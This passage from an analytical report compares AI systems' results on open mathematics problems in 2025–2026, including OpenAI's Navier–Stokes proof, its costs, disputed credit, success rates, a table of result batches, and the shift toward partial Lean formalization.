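5. On 5 September, about 88 hours after the start, a group of roughly 10,000 agents had a proof. GPT-6 Astra needed another 17 hours to write and check it in Lean.

The theorem is that a fluid that starts at rest and is pushed by a smooth outside force can reach unlimited speed in a finite time. This counts as a solution under the official statement of the prize problem. The theorem doesn't settle whether the same can happen without an outside force.

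OpenAI's agents used about 130 billion output tokens on the Millennium problem they solved and 300 billion on all the problems together. Axios reported that OpenAI executives put the cost of the solution in the "millions of dollars". According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, six Millennium problems were still open before the announcement, so OpenAI tried six and solved one. One in six isn't a fair success rate, because OpenAI abandoned the other five partway through.

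The rumor that started the effort turned out to be about work by Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University. They had solved the problem for a fluid with no viscosity and an outside force acting on it, and OpenAI acknowledges that they solved it first. Buckmaster publicly asked whether OpenAI had learned of a promising direction from their work. OpenAI says that nobody there saw the work before its release, but it can't rule out that anonymized data from the two men's use of its products helped improve its models. Aletheia's designers had worried that a model might repeat old papers without credit, whereas this concern was about unpublished research.

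### The 45% success rate

On 21 September OpenAI said that the model had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems. Leech and colleagues contrast October's 9% success rate with an earlier rate of 45%, which probably relates to this claim. They attribute the 45% to an earlier OpenAI announcement and link to a social media post by Glazer, which dates from 23 September according to its ID number. They don't say which set of problems the 45% refers to.

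If the 45% was the share of problems solved, 100 solutions would mean that OpenAI had tried about 220 problems. If those were among the roughly 4,000 in the October pool, the other 3,780 or so would have produced about 270 of the 372 families, a rate of 7%. A simple explanation for the fall from 45% would be that OpenAI began with problems it thought promising and then tried thousands of others. But the 45% could also be a benchmark score or the share of runs that succeeded, in which case the two rates would not be comparable.

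### The batches side by side

| Batch | Source of the problems | Tried | Solved | Cost | Checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, October 2025 | Bloom's Erdős website | unknown | None; ten published solutions found | unknown | Comparison with the literature |
| Aletheia, January 2026 | Bloom's Erdős website | 700 | 2 in full, 2 in part; 9 already known | unknown | Human experts |
| First Proof, February 2026 | Ten questions whose authors had unpublished answers | 10 | At least 5, probably | unknown | Human experts |
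| Unit distance, May 2026 | A collection of Erdős problems | unknown | 1 | unknown | Human experts and Lean |
| Jacobian conjecture, July 2026 | A famous conjecture from 1939 | unknown | 1 | unknown | Direct calculation |
| Ten advances, August 2026 | OpenAI's own selection | More than 10; 500 by rumor | 10 results, some partial | $2,000 in total, without failures | Lean for all ten |
| Navier–Stokes, September 2026 | The Clay list and a few other problems | 6 Millennium problems and some others | 1 Millennium problem and 1 related question | Millions of dollars | Lean |
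| October release, 2026 | An unpublished pool | About 4,000 | 372 families, about 234 of them in full | Roughly $100 to $1,000 per result | Lean for 42% of top-line results |

#### From one list to many fields

In December 2025, DeepMind gave Aletheia a single list of questions, all of which had interested Erdős. The ten results of August covered about eight areas, and the October release covers 17 fields. Most of this change comes from which problems the developers chose, rather than from models learning new subjects. Aletheia couldn't have solved a problem in algebraic geometry, because its list didn't include any. OpenAI's February model probably solved half of the First Proof questions, which came from experts in several specialized fields, so models could do research-level work outside combinatorics months before October.

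The new model did solve harder problems. The experts on the Aletheia team thought that the right specialist could easily have answered almost any of the open questions it settled. That wasn't true of the Unique Games Conjecture, which specialists had worked on for 24 years. Problem selection can't explain this difference, since a weak model couldn't have proved that conjecture however the problems were chosen. FrontierMath Erdős gives the cleanest comparison because its list of 68 conjectures stayed the same. GPT-6 Astra solved five of them over all of Epoch AI's attempts, and the October model may have solved up to 12 more.

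#### From chosen examples to a bulk release

OpenAI showed ten successes and no failures in August, then published hundreds of results in October along with the approximate number of problems it had tried. The company decided to improve its disclosure partly in response to its advisers, and the change has nothing to do with the model's ability.

If the rumor that OpenAI tried 500 problems in August is right, the 37-fold growth from 10 results to 372 has two parts. OpenAI tried eight times as many problems in October, and the share that led to a published result rose from 2% to 9%, a factor of about 4.6. The higher share reflects both a better model and less strict selection of problems. In August OpenAI chose only problems that had seen no progress for ten years, while the October catalogue includes results such as the one on the game of Snaky. The split between the two parts depends on the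 rumored number. If OpenAI had tried only 100 problems in August, the share would have been about the same in both months, and the larger pool would explain nearly all of the growth.

Spending per successful result was similar in August and October. The August average of $200 falls within the $100 to $1,000 range that Leech and colleagues estimate for October, although the two figures measure slightly different things. Total spending must have been much higher in October, mainly because OpenAI paid for thousands of attempts.

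OpenAI apparently used the same internal model for the Navier–Stokes proof and the October results, though training continued in September and the October version may have been stronger. The Navier–Stokes proof took 130 billion tokens. Leech and colleagues estimate that an average October result took 1 to 20 million, which would make the proof's total at least 6,500 times as large. People also steered the September agents by moving them between problems and passing on ideas, whereas nearly every October result came from one prompt. The difference between a Millennium problem and a typical October family of results therefore reflects computation and human direction at least as much as the model. The October results on the zeta function and the Hodge conjecture fit this pattern, since they also needed more than the standard procedure.

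#### From complete to partial formalization

All ten August results had Lean proofs on the day of publication, compared with 42% of the top-line results in October. The number of formalized results still rose, from ten to about 300.

A smaller share of the October proofs were formalized, partly because OpenAI released unformalized proofs too, as its advisers had recommended. With the earlier batch of ten results, it could wait until every proof had passed the checker or leave out any that hadn't. Nobody outside the company knows whether it held some back. The October release also covers more fields, which lowered the share further because some of the unformalized proofs rely on large areas of number theory and geometry that nobody has yet written in Lean.

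A complete set of Lean proofs is more reassuring to readers, but waiting for one causes the kind of delay that AGMAI objected to later in October.
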